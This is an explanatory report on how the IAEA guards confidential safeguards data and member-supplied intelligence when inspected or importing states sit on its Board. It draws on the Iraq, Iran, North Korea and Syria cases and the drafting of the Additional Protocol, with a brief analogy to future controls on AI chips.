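# Protecting sensitive technical and intelligence information when importing states sit on control bodies

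## What do control bodies know, and why does it matter when importing states join them?

Governments have set up international organisations, or standing groups of states, to decide who may buy technologies that are both useful and dangerous, or to check what buyers do with them. These control bodies gather confidential material as they work. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, founded in 1957. It promotes civil nuclear energy and runs safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection measures for verifying that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Director General reports on individual states to the 35-country Board of Governors, and a state under inspection can have a seat on it.

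Iraq had a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors for most of the 1980s. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets Iraq, Republic of* lists Board terms for 1980–82, 1983–85, 1986–88 and 1989–91, among others. Terms run from one September General Conference to another, so Iraq sat on the Board for about eight of the eleven years up to autumn 1991. The IAEA's *Statement Made By the Governor from Iraq in the Board of Governors* (1987) records an Iraqi governor's statement to the Board in February of that year. Over the same period, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. Baute, then head of the IAEA's Iraq office, conceded in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that safeguards had enough loopholes for the programme to stay undetected for a decade.

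The claim that Iraq also learned from an Iraqi on the inspectorate is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* identifies him as the physicist Abdul-Wahid Al-Saji and says his service gave Baghdad a complete understanding of inspection procedures. The article gives no dates for that service, and for this part of the story it relies on Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist who left the country in 1994 and whose testimony is disputed.

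Iraq could also learn how inspections worked by hosting them, as it had for years. Ordinary IAEA inspections were never a surprise, according to *Interview with David Kay* (Kay, 2000), the recollections of an IAEA official who led early inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Hamza described escorts who walked inspectors along fixed paths that avoided the secret buildings. Iraq later admitted to UN inspectors that it had meant to divert its safeguarded reactor fuel to a bomb after the routine inspection of November 1990. Any inspected state could have worked out that timing, even without a seat on a control body.

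It is hard to show what Iraq gained from its seat on the IAEA Board. According to *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, Hamza told O'Neill that Iraq avoided ordering even ordinary documents from the IAEA because "you might get asked questions". It used front companies, conferences and students abroad instead. Kay's complaint about the seat was political. The first draft of UN Security Council Resolution 687, the 1991 ceasefire terms that obliged Iraq to disarm, left the IAEA out. France insisted on a role for it, and the compromise gave the job to the Director General and bypassed the Board, because Iraq was "almost always" on it and was unlikely to favour tough inspections. The Iraqi case is therefore only weak evidence that a Board seat yields secrets, though it is good evidence that an inspected state can help oversee its own inspectors.

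Iran's terms on the IAEA Board of Governors are easier to date, because the IAEA's *Country Factsheets Iran, Islamic Republic of* lists six, the last for 2001–2003. The General Conference elected Iran on 20 September 2001, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (2001). The IAEA (2001) membership list for that year also includes Libya, which had a clandestine weapons programme of its own. In the IAEA (2003) record of the Board's March meeting, the Director General told governors that information about fuel-cycle facilities under development in Iran had reached IAEA staff in September 2002, halfway through Iran's term. Iran was still a member when the Board took up its case that June, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting, Vienna, June 16-20*. The chairwoman's closing statement (IAEA, 2003) expressed concern at the number of Iran's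 past failures.

The fact sheet, which the IAEA updated in early 2026, lists no later Board term for Iran. Iran won a post in September 2025, over American objections, but Iran News Daily's *IAEA Archives* (2025) identifies the post as vice-chair of the General Conference, a different organ. Iran has thus been off the Board through two decades of argument about its programme, and the leaks in those years did not come through an Iranian governor.

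### Staff, board and assembly

Supplier states are those whose firms make or export a controlled technology, and importing states depend on others for it. Iraq, an importer in the 1980s, had a safeguarded stock of highly enriched uranium made up of almost 14 kilograms from Russia and a little over 12 from France. The main suppliers of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and nearly all other countries import them. So far, national governments, above all the US government, have mainly controlled those chips.

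The IAEA divides its work among three organs, and most international control bodies have a similar structure. The Secretariat is the permanent staff, including inspectors and analysts, and is led by the Director General. The General Conference is the yearly meeting of all members, which numbered 182 in September 2026. The Board usually meets five times a year, makes most of the policy and decides most questions by simple majority, with one vote per state.

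Each year the outgoing IAEA Board designates 13 of the 35 members, choosing the states most advanced in nuclear technology, with an allowance for regions that would otherwise have none. The General Conference elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms, 11 each year. Suppliers mostly join by designation and importers mostly by election, so the IAEA has had a broadened board, one that includes both, from the start. Adversaries also sit on the Board together. *IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, lists both Russia and Ukraine as members at a time when the Director General was briefing the Board on the Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant, which Russian troops had seized from Ukraine.

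The Secretariat is also divided internally. Kay recalled that the safeguards staff had developed rules to keep even the Director General out of their files. A Director General needs votes from the members, most of them developing countries that cared more about technical aid than about inspections, and the inspectors feared this would influence him.

### Four kinds of information

A control body gets its information from four sources. The nuclear examples below come from safeguards practice, and the chip examples show what a comparable body for chips would collect.

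| Origin | Nuclear example | Chip example |
|---|---|---|
| A state declares it | Quantity and location of the enriched uranium at a research reactor | A government's list of data centres that hold imported AI chips |
| Inspectors find it | Uranium particles on a swab from a building the state called unused | A gap between the chips a buyer ordered and those in its server racks |
| A firm reveals it in confidence | An equipment maker's invoices | A manufacturer's schedule of which customers get how many chips |
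| An intelligence service supplies it | Satellite photographs of buried equipment | An intercepted message about a shell company that reships chips |

Secrecy serves a different purpose in each row. A firm wants to keep its invoices from competitors, while inspectors want to keep them from the buyer. Kay found that companies that had sold equipment to Iraq would not cooperate until their own governments told them to, and that the invoices were then extremely valuable. Iraqi officials admitted to whatever quantity they thought the inspectors knew about, so inspectors could catch a false declaration only while Iraq did not know what figure they had.

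Intelligence is normally shared under originator control, which means the supplier decides who else may see it. In 1991 American analysts saw on satellite photographs that Iraq had buried equipment near its main nuclear research centre before inspectors arrived and was digging it up again as they left. The IAEA team wanted to go back and show the photographs to Iraqi officials. Washington refused, and Kay heard secondhand that President Bush had made the decision personally. The Iraqis then said they had no idea what the inspectors were talking about. The inspectors broke the deadlock with their own pictures of a convoy carrying calutrons, large magnet-based machines for enriching uranium. These were more useful for confronting Iraq than better intelligence that the team needed another government's permission to show.

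Need-to-know limits each person in an organisation to the information their task requires. This reduces the damage any one person can do, but it can also leave people without information they need. Iraqi security officers moved the calutrons onto an army base without telling its commander. Believing he had nothing to hide, he let the inspectors climb his water tower, from which they filmed the convoy leaving. Need-to-know also caused problems at the IAEA. When staff turnover at the end of 1993 left only the leader of its Iraq team in place, the newcomers had to rebuild what their predecessors had known. Baute's remedy was to let information circulate within the team and keep strict need-to-know for material sensitive enough to require it.

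### Four ways of losing it

A member state can use what it lawfully receives for its own ends. After each inspection in Iraq, the IAEA wrote a formal report that any member could request, whether or not it sat on the Board. Kay's secretary kept track of who asked for copies, and the first two were always Iraq and Iran. Such access harms the control effort, because a state with something to hide can learn what the inspectors have found and what they have missed. Disclosing commercial information harms the firm it concerns, for instance when a government with its own chip industry sees a foreign manufacturer's order book. Sharing intelligence can harm the source by revealing how it was collected. The United States gave Iraq classified satellite intelligence during the Iran-Iraq war in the 1980s, and the Middle East Policy Council article argues that Baghdad learned from it what American satellites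 could see and how to fool them. Iraq later built two enrichment plants to the same plans but made them look different from above.

A member can also leak confidential material to the press or public. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document on alleged weapons work in Iran. According to the news agency's account, which Carnegie Endowment (2012) analysed, officials of a country critical of Iran had supplied it to strengthen the case for stopping the programme. Such a leak first harms the inspected state, which is accused in public on evidence the Board has not weighed. It then harms the control effort. Some developing countries already suspected that intelligence-driven safeguards were a cover for Western spying, and the 2012 leak fitted that suspicion.

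Staff can leak as well, although outsiders often cannot tell whether staff or a member government did it. Around 1988 a classified IAEA safeguards report reached the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, which presented it as proof that nuclear material was going missing everywhere. States that had done nothing wrong came under suspicion. Kay thought the report was so technical that it was easy to misread badly, and he did not say who had leaked it. The Director General had him rewrite it in a form suitable for everyone to read, reasoning that a classification the IAEA could not enforce only made the contents look more important. The IAEA's confidentiality rules bind its staff, but Kay thought that classifying a UN document in those years did almost nothing to keep it secret.

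When staff leak intelligence, they do the most harm to its source. A photograph reveals a camera's abilities, and an informant's report may reveal the informant. Leaks also harm the control effort, because intelligence services that expect exposure stop supplying information. American officials argued among themselves over what they could release to the inspectors, partly because they did not regard the UN or the IAEA as secure, and the briefers worked from what amounted to a script. According to Baute, governments sent the IAEA a "tremendous amount of information" in the later 1990s once they found that its Iraq team could handle sensitive material reliably.

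Finally, someone with no right of access can steal the information. Kay's team in Baghdad assumed their hotel rooms and bus were bugged, so they planned the next day's inspection while walking beside noisy roads. If Iraq had overheard them, it would have had time to move the equipment again. Such a theft harms the control effort, but a thief who gets into the central files can take declarations, findings, invoices and intelligence together, which also exposes the inspected state, the firm and the source. This risk depends little on who sits on the board, and new members add to it chiefly because each delegation keeps copies in another capital.

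### Why importing states want a seat

States were already demanding seats on the IAEA's Board when the agency was being set up. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, describes the twelve-state talks of 1956, where India's delegate warned that a few industrially advanced countries would dominate the Board and create "in the atomic age a colonial situation". Burma feared a monopoly. Egypt argued that if seats were to depend on nuclear superiority, the states claiming it should have to prove it. Belgium, then a leading producer of uranium ore, replied that there would be no agency without the producers. The compromise was a Board of 23 members drawn from eight regions. Amendments that took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1990 changed its make-up and brought it to its present size. Members adopted a further amendment in 1999, but it has still not entered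 into force.

Importing states have practical reasons to want access to a control body's information. Its decisions determine whether they get reactors, fuel or chips, and on what conditions, and a finding against one of them can cut off its supply. But a vote does little for a government that cannot judge what it is voting on. Supplier states have their own intelligence services and firms that know who ordered what. A member without either can accept or reject the Secretariat's conclusion but has few means of testing it.

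Something similar happened over Iraq. Kay recalled that the Director General, Hans Blix, regularly called together the five permanent members of the Security Council, a group with no standing in the IAEA's Statute, for consultations that were "pretty full and frank". The rest of the Board received the formal report after each inspection, the same report that Iraq and Iran collected.

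## What rules protect confidential information inside the IAEA?

Most of what the IAEA knows about a country's nuclear plants comes from the operators' own records. Each operator reports to its government, the government declares the material to the Secretariat in Vienna, inspectors check the declaration on site, and a small part of the result goes to the Board of Governors. Most of the confidentiality rules for this information come from the IAEA's Statute, the standard safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol of 1997. The IAEA published the standard agreement in 1972 as INFCIRC/153 for states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Additional Protocol widens inspectors' access in the states that accept it. By the end of June 2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol, according to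 the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

### From the plant to Vienna

The earliest protection limits the IAEA to requesting the minimum information it needs to do its job. This limit is in paragraph 8 of the standard agreement, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' collection of treaty texts, *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A state can also ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The state then doesn't have to send the information to Vienna, provided it keeps the information available for further examination.

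Keeping a drawing at the plant is probably the strongest protection in the system, because the drawing then cannot leak from the IAEA's files. But analysts in Vienna cannot compare it with a satellite photograph or an older declaration, so they depend on what their colleagues noticed during the visit.

A firm cannot claim this protection by itself. Under the rules of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, an operator that wants a document withheld must identify the document, or the part of it, and give full reasons. The regulator then weighs the firm's competitive position against the United States' promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

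A state can hide a manufacturing process in a similar way. Inspectors divide a plant into areas and measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), a history written at Brookhaven National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, a state may request a special area around a single step that involves a commercial secret. Inspectors can then account for the material without seeing that step.

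Much of the information that leaves the country now goes through the State Declarations Portal, a secure website that the IAEA opened in 2017. It carries accounting reports, Additional Protocol declarations and questionnaires about plant design. By mid-2025, 127 states had joined, about two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The portal also keeps a history of these exchanges, which helps staff who take over a country file but creates another record that could be stolen.

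### Inspectors on site

Under paragraph 9 of the standard agreement, the IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector it assigns there. If the state objects, the IAEA must propose someone else, and the Director General can refer repeated refusals to the Board when they impede inspections. A government can use this rule to keep out an inspector it suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service, but a state that is violating the agreement can also use it to keep out a skilled inspector who might catch it.

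The Additional Protocol made secrecy on site harder, because it gives inspectors access to places where a state has declared no nuclear material. They usually give 24 hours' notice, and as little as two hours when they are already visiting the site. In return, Article 7 allows a state to request managed access, under which it agrees with the IAEA on limits to what the inspectors see. It can do so for any of three reasons:

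- to stop the spread of information that would help others to make nuclear weapons;
- to meet safety or physical protection requirements;
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

Committee 24, which the Board set up in 1996 to negotiate the Protocol, argued at length over that list. Germany wanted it to include "classified" information, citing a late-1950s agreement with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands to keep centrifuge technology for enriching uranium secret. Germany called that agreement one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever. The Netherlands, although a partner in the agreement, objected that a state could classify whatever it wanted. The committee left the word out and covered centrifuges through the first item on the list.

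The state has the final say on which of its information is commercially sensitive. The IAEA has the final say on what its inspectors must do to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material at the location, and managed access may not prevent them from doing it. Greece asked the committee to write the IAEA's right to decide into Article 7, but the chairman thought this unnecessary because everyone already understood the article that way. The right therefore rests on the meeting records, which are weaker support than treaty text if a state refuses access. Rosenthal and colleagues also found nothing in the records on how the state and the IAEA are to agree on limits when inspectors have given only short notice.

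### Inside the Secretariat

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. The ban is subject to their responsibilities to the IAEA, so an inspector can still report to a superior. Staff also swear an oath, which in the IAEA's 1959 staff regulations commits them to act "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience" and to take no instructions from any government.

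Paragraph 5 of the standard agreement also limits specific information to staff who need it for their safeguards duties. Rules from the 1960s, which still apply in the few states that have safeguards but never joined the NPT, are more exact about who may know. They allow inspectors to disclose a secret to the Director General and to colleagues whom the Director General authorises. The safeguards staff whom Kay remembered reversed this arrangement by trying to keep the Director General out of their files.

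### How Article 15 came about

The Secretariat's first two drafts of the Additional Protocol had no article on confidentiality and relied on the existing paragraph 5. After Mexico complained at the March 1996 Board meeting, the third draft included one sentence requiring the IAEA to maintain "a stringent regime" for handling secrets.

At the committee's first session that July, Japan objected that the Protocol would greatly increase the confidential material reaching Vienna, but the sentence contained no mechanism for protecting it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, had an annex of principles, measures and procedures. Spain also wanted the text to spell out the IAEA's responsibilities after a leak, although it said the agency had never had a problem with confidentiality.

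Spain's compliment is hard to reconcile with Kay's account that a classified safeguards report had reached *Der Spiegel* about eight years earlier. Rosenthal and colleagues also knew of no case in which the IAEA had broken its duty under paragraph 5. Both statements could still be true if a member government leaked the report, since paragraph 5 binds the IAEA, not member governments.

The Secretariat agreed that the article needed more detail, but argued that the Protocol should contain a clear legal duty and leave out practical measures, because physical protection of information would need constant improvement. It was also studying penalty clauses for staff, similar to those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Several delegations still tried to add more to the text.

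| State | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | List what the regime must contain; have the Board approve it and receive a yearly report | Mostly accepted, with periodic review by the Board in place of the yearly report |
| Spain | Spell out the IAEA's own responsibility if it fails to keep a secret | Replaced by a requirement for breach procedures |
| Germany | Oblige each member state to treat a breach by IAEA staff as a violation of its own secrecy laws | Not in the text |
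| Brazil | Commit the IAEA and the injured state to use all available means against the person responsible | Not in the text |
| South Korea | Create an independent commission of a few states to monitor and enforce the regime | Not in the text |

The final Article 15 obliges the IAEA to maintain "a stringent regime to ensure effective protection against disclosure" of secrets. The regime must include general principles and measures for handling confidential information, conditions of staff employment, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. The Board approves and periodically reviews it. Germany, Iran, the United States, Turkey and Nigeria resisted a deletion proposed by Britain so that the same regime would also cover information from the older agreements. An earlier draft treated breach procedures as part of staff employment conditions. Germany objected that they should extend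 further, and the committee listed them separately.

The Secretariat had a good case for flexibility on technology, since nobody in 1997 could have written sensible treaty language for a web portal that opened twenty years later. The case is much weaker for penalties, which Germany, Brazil and South Korea were asking about, because penalties do not go out of date in the same way.

### The regime of 1997

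The Secretariat sent its confidentiality regime to the Board in February 1997 as document GOV/2897, while the committee was still at work. The Board generally endorsed it in March and asked for a supplement. On 15 May the Board approved the Additional Protocol. In a press release that month, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA recognised that some of the new measures were sensitive and said it was updating its protection of secrets. A group of experts under Steven McIntosh of Australia discussed the supplement on 6 November. The Secretariat issued the revised version on 14 November as GOV/2959, and the Board then adopted it. Further papers followed in 1998, 1999 and 2002, and the 1998 paper included notices reminding staff of their obligations.

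Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Kazem Gharib Abadi, described the confidentiality rules in a letter that the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). He was making a complaint and had good reason to present the rights of inspected states as strongly as possible, but he cited paragraph numbers that other governments could check. By his account, both papers allow a state to ask the IAEA to classify a particular document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency may not declassify it without that state's consent.

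This resembles originator control over intelligence. It protects the document but does much less to limit what the Director General may write after reading it. Reports to the Board carry a different label. The cover of the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015), for example, is marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only". Iran objected in 2021 that a restricted label was no substitute for a confidential one. The difference matters because the Board can release a restricted report, and Iran and the Secretariat disagree about whether the Board needs the inspected state's permission to do so.

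Staff Regulation 1.06, which the ambassador quoted from a 2002 edition, forbids IAEA staff to share unpublished information they know through their position, except in the course of their duties or with the Director General's authorisation. They may not use it for private advantage, and they need written approval to publish anything based on it. These obligations continue after they leave. On departure, staff must also affirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards material and promise never to disclose what they learned.

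### What the Board sees

Paragraph 5 forbids the IAEA to communicate safeguards information to "any State, organization or person", with an exception for the Board. Governors may receive specific information about safeguards in a particular state, but "only to the extent necessary" for the IAEA to carry out its responsibilities. The agreement does not define what is necessary. In practice the Director General judges this first, when deciding what to put in a report.

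Governors therefore learn a great deal about a few countries and little about the rest. When the Secretariat cannot resolve its questions about a state, the Director General reports on that state by name, sometimes in great technical detail, and staff give governors informal briefings. Members without a Board seat can also read the reports on GovAtom, a restricted website. Iran has argued that the amount of detail breaches paragraph 5. The opposite view is at least as strong, because the Board needs the evidence to decide whether a state has broken its agreement, and paragraph 5 can be read to allow sharing it.

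For everyone else, the main source is the annual Safeguards Implementation Report. Rosenthal and colleagues note that it gives general results from the Additional Protocol but not results for individual states. The report for 2007 covered 82 states that had both a standard agreement and a Protocol in force. The Secretariat concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 47 of them. For the other 35, it reached that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still looking for undeclared activities.

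The public receives even less. In the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the Secretariat invited the Board to release only the Safeguards Statement, which contains the overall conclusions, along with its background section and summary. Both that report and the one for 2014 are nonetheless available on Arms Control Law, a public website.

The IAEA's rules for publishing safeguards information have tightened. Under the 1960s rules, the Board could publish a summarised list of safeguarded items on its own authority. Under the standard agreement of 1972, it needs the consent of the states directly concerned to publish even summarised information on nuclear material.

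An inspected state learns more about its own case than a governor from another country normally would. Article 10 of the Additional Protocol gives the IAEA 60 days to tell the state what it did there and 30 days to report its results on any question the IAEA had raised. The state receives the IAEA's conclusions every year. Argentina also wanted the analysis behind those conclusions, but the committee did not add it. The Secretariat explained that it did not normally report detailed inspection results to states unless there was a discrepancy or some other problem.

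### Should governors see more?

Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued for more openness in a paper published by FDD (2017), a Washington think tank. The IAEA's internal guidelines set minimum goals for each facility and state, covering how much material inspectors must verify and how quickly. Heinonen objected that the annual report no longer showed whether inspectors had met these goals, so readers could see that problems had occurred but could not judge whether the problems weakened the conclusions. He argued that members who pay for safeguards should be able to tell what their money achieves. He accepted that the IAEA must protect confidential information and wanted it to report better within that limit.

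The methods have changed since then, but much of his complaint still applies. A team of staff now works out how a given state could acquire material for a weapon and how long each route would take, then sets targets for detecting the steps. By mid-2025 the Secretariat had done this for 45 states under a revised procedure, which it explained informally to 25 Board members and other interested governments. According to the IAEA in 2025, the Secretariat also reviews whether inspectors met their objectives and sends the results to senior managers in the safeguards department. Governors can therefore learn how staff set targets more easily than whether staff met them in a particular country.

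The Secretariat maintains that it can distinguish between states without discriminating against any of them, and it may be right. But a government that suspects its inspections are harsher than its neighbour's cannot use a report that does not compare the two to check.

There are also strong arguments for secrecy. A state planning to cheat could use a table of detection targets by country to see where the IAEA was least likely to detect it. Australia told the committee in 1996 that physical protection could be unusually strict in regions of tension, and that inspectors had no need to know its details. Above all, states control most of the information the IAEA receives, and they supply less when they fear exposure.

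The negotiation of the Protocol's list of sensitive manufacturing activities shows this last effect. The Secretariat wanted each state to declare its annual production and its production capacity for items such as centrifuge parts. Brazil called the figures sensitive, and Belgium warned that firms would be reluctant to release actual production figures because of the commercial implications. The United States replied that inspectors needed both numbers to spot a large gap between them, which might point to undeclared work. The final text asks only for "a description of the scale of operations" at each location, so concern for commercial secrecy deprived inspectors of a useful check.

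This is a good argument for protecting drawings, production figures and future inspection plans, but a poor one for withholding whether inspectors met last year's goals. Those results reveal no firm's secrets if the Secretariat groups them by type of facility. Grouping gives less protection for enrichment plants, because few countries have them. A line for "enrichment plants, Latin America" would point to one or two states, and a weakness from last year may still exist. For common types of reactor, where each group would contain many countries, it is hard to see what harm the figures would do.

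### After a breach

The clearest sanction against serving staff is dismissal, which Article VII.E of the IAEA's Statute provides for under regulations that the Board makes. Former staff are still bound by confidentiality but can no longer be dismissed. In October 1996, Brazil cited the difficulty of prosecuting former inspectors as a reason to give the IAEA less information. Germany's proposal would have helped by bringing such cases under national law. Without it, a prosecutor needs a domestic statute that happens to cover the disclosure and must also deal with staff immunities for official work.

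Iran accused Heinonen of breaching confidentiality after he left the IAEA. Its 2021 letter gave no details, and Iran was then still asking the agency to investigate and report the result to it. Iran also asked for a mechanism to handle such complaints, nearly 24 years after the Board approved a Protocol that requires procedures for alleged breaches.

A state can also hold the IAEA itself responsible. When delegations asked about this in 1996, the Secretariat pointed to paragraph 17 of the standard agreement, under which the state and the IAEA settle such claims in accordance with international law. A settlement may include an apology or compensation, but it cannot make the information secret again.

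The confidentiality rules constrain member states least. Article VII.F binds the Director General and the staff, while paragraph 5 and Article 15 bind the IAEA, and none of them sets a penalty for a government whose diplomat gives a restricted report to a journalist. The General Conference can suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds vote, but only for persistent violations, and the source would first have to be identified among the many delegations with access. Iran argues that the duty of confidentiality extends to every member and organ of the IAEA, but in 2021 it asked only that the Director General remind members of their responsibilities and investigate possible violations, and that the IAEA consider a commission to monitor confidentiality and settle disputes. South Korea had suggested a similar commission in 1996.

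## How does the IAEA handle intelligence supplied by member states?

The confidentiality rules mainly protect what a state tells the IAEA about itself. Intelligence, by contrast, is material that one government gives the IAEA about another, often without the second government's knowledge. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) calls anything that a state, an organisation or an individual volunteers about another state "third-party information". This includes reports of suspicious purchases and facts that governments collect "through national means", a diplomatic phrase that covers spy satellites, intercepts and informants.

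### Why Iraq changed the practice

Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards* (2012) that until the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors spent nearly all their effort checking the accounts for nuclear material at declared sites, a method not designed to find undeclared ones. Iraq could therefore build a weapons programme while, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, it was "outwardly in full compliance". Someone has to point inspectors towards undeclared sites, and states with satellites and spies are well placed to do it.

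In 1991 the IAEA set up a unit to analyse open sources and told its Board that it was using public information and material that member states had gathered by national means. The Secretariat wrote its first evaluation of a whole state in 1995. In 2005 the General Conference invited governments to report suspicious purchase enquiries and exports they had refused.

Intelligence is still a very small part of the information the IAEA receives. According to the IAEA, states send it about 700,000 lines of nuclear accounting data a year, but only about 150 reports of refused purchase enquiries. Volume is a poor measure of influence, though, because one photograph can open a case that accounting data would not have raised. States with little or no nuclear material and no Additional Protocol send the IAEA very little, so it adds other states' export reports and open sources to their files. Many developing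 countries fit that description, so outside information can make up more of their files than it does for a country with many reactors.

### From an offer to the Board

Member states usually pass intelligence to the IAEA informally. *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, by Peter Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, quotes an account by Tariq Rauf, a former Canadian diplomat, and Robert Kelley, a former American weapons scientist, who both worked in the Secretariat during the Iran inquiry. In their account, a government gives papers or files to a special assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of safeguards, or it holds a closed briefing at its own mission, from which IAEA staff may leave with only their notes.

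Member states have often altered intelligence before they give it to the IAEA. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes how a state may degrade a photograph, which makes it harder to authenticate. Blurring hides the camera's resolution, but it can also remove the shadows and surface details that an analyst would use to check where and when the photograph was taken.

Safeguards staff then compare the material with the state's declarations, inspection results, laboratory samples, trade data, scientific journals and pictures from about 20 commercial satellite companies. For example, they check a country's declared depleted uranium against a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some treatment machines use the metal as shielding. If a secret photograph shows a suspicious building, analysts can order a commercial picture of it and show that to the suspected state instead.

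For each country with a safeguards agreement, the IAEA has an evaluation group led by a country officer. The group's report goes through a divisional review, a departmental committee and a separate quality check. The IAEA reported in 2014 that some third-party information had proved not credible and some had proved accurate, but it gave no numbers.

When a lead passes this vetting, the IAEA always approaches the state concerned first. It may send a letter asking for clarification, or request an inspection or access to a site. The IAEA says this resolves the concern in most cases. If there are credible signs of weapons work in a state with a standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA informs the Board. The Director General then has to decide how much to include in the report.

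Rauf and Kelley complained that the IAEA had no established process for sharing intelligence with the accused state or with the Board. The IAEA's account does not contradict this, because the agency can question a state without showing it the evidence behind the question. Rauf and Kelley also argued that the IAEA could not act as a "feedback loop" that tells intelligence agencies which of their claims are true. If it did, inspectors would in effect be collecting intelligence for the agencies that had briefed them.

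### North Korea's waste sites, 1993

In the North Korean case, the whole Board saw the intelligence. North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in 1992 and declared that it had once separated a small amount of plutonium. Samples from its Yongbyon nuclear centre suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs showed two sites there that looked like stores for the resulting waste, which North Korea appeared to have disguised. Blix, the Director General, asked for a special inspection of both sites, and North Korea refused.

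In February 1993 the Secretariat showed the photographs to the Board in a closed session, with US permission. Two years earlier the United States had refused to let Kay's team show similar pictures to Iraqi officials. The Board declared it essential to verify that North Korea's initial report was correct and complete, and gave the country a month to open the sites. North Korea objected that the IAEA was relying on another country's intelligence, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board referred the case to the UN Security Council in April, with China and Libya voting against.

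The photographs showed inspectors where to look, but the evidence that the declaration was false came from the IAEA's own samples, so a governor who distrusted the Americans could still have accepted that North Korea had something to explain. The recent discoveries in Iraq also helped. Michael Wilson, Australia's governor at the time, called Iraq "a necessary stimulus" for handling North Korea in the subtitle of his memoir, *Safeguards and the IAEA Board of Governors*.

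Showing the pictures also risked revealing something about what American satellites could see to Libya and Syria, which were both in the room.

### The Niger papers, 2003

In 2003 the IAEA exposed forged documents behind a US and British allegation that Iraq was trying to revive its weapons programme by importing uranium from Niger. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and the allegations "unfounded", according to Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*.

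VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that the IAEA compared the format, contents and signatures of the suspect papers with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government. The IAEA also discussed the charges with Iraq.

The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days after ElBaradei spoke, did not dispute his finding. According to the paper, a foreign government gave the documents to the United States, which passed them to the IAEA in February after the IAEA asked for information about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium. The United States expressed concern about the documents' veracity at the time.

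To show that the papers were forged, the IAEA needed the papers themselves and genuine letters from a cooperative government for comparison. It did not need to know who had forged them. Niger could supply the letters and was not the state under investigation. If the documents had appeared to come from an Iraqi ministry, the IAEA would have had to ask Baghdad for genuine examples, and an accused government has an obvious motive to call everything a fake.

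### Syria's reactor, 2008

In the Syrian case, the intelligence reached the IAEA only after the site had been destroyed. Israeli aircraft bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. The United States did not brief the IAEA until 24 April 2008, when it presented evidence that the building had been a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. ElBaradei criticised the delay, and he criticised Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could examine it.

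Syria had by then cleared the rubble and put up a new building. Inspectors made one visit, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium that Syria had not declared. Syria blamed Israeli missiles for the particles and said the destroyed building had been a non-nuclear military one. It then refused further access. The Director General did not report until May 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. That June, the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement.

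Seven and a half months of secrecy protected American and Israeli sources, and American officials said they had also feared provoking a wider conflict. But inspectors lost the chance to see the reactor while it stood. Some people never accepted the finding, including Yousry Abushady, a former head of section in the safeguards department, who called the reactor charge false in a comment on Jenkins's article. An inspection in the summer of 2007 would have left much less room for that argument, but it would also have warned Syria that someone had found the site.

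### The "alleged studies" on Iran

The Iranian case shows most clearly how originator control affects an accused state. Common Dreams (2008), a progressive American news site, reported that American intelligence acquired a set of documents in 2004 on what looked like secret weapons research. Most were electronic files, allegedly stolen from an Iranian researcher's laptop. They concerned uranium processing, high-explosive tests and a missile nose cone that could carry a nuclear warhead. The IAEA called them the "alleged studies".

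In February 2008 Heinonen, then head of safeguards, showed member states a chart, based on the documents, of how the supposed project was organised. The IAEA considered the material credible because it seemed to come from several sources and periods, was detailed, and appeared "generally consistent". Iran called the documents forgeries. According to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), which is critical of the agency, the IAEA complained that Iran had addressed the documents' "style and format of presentation" but not their substance.

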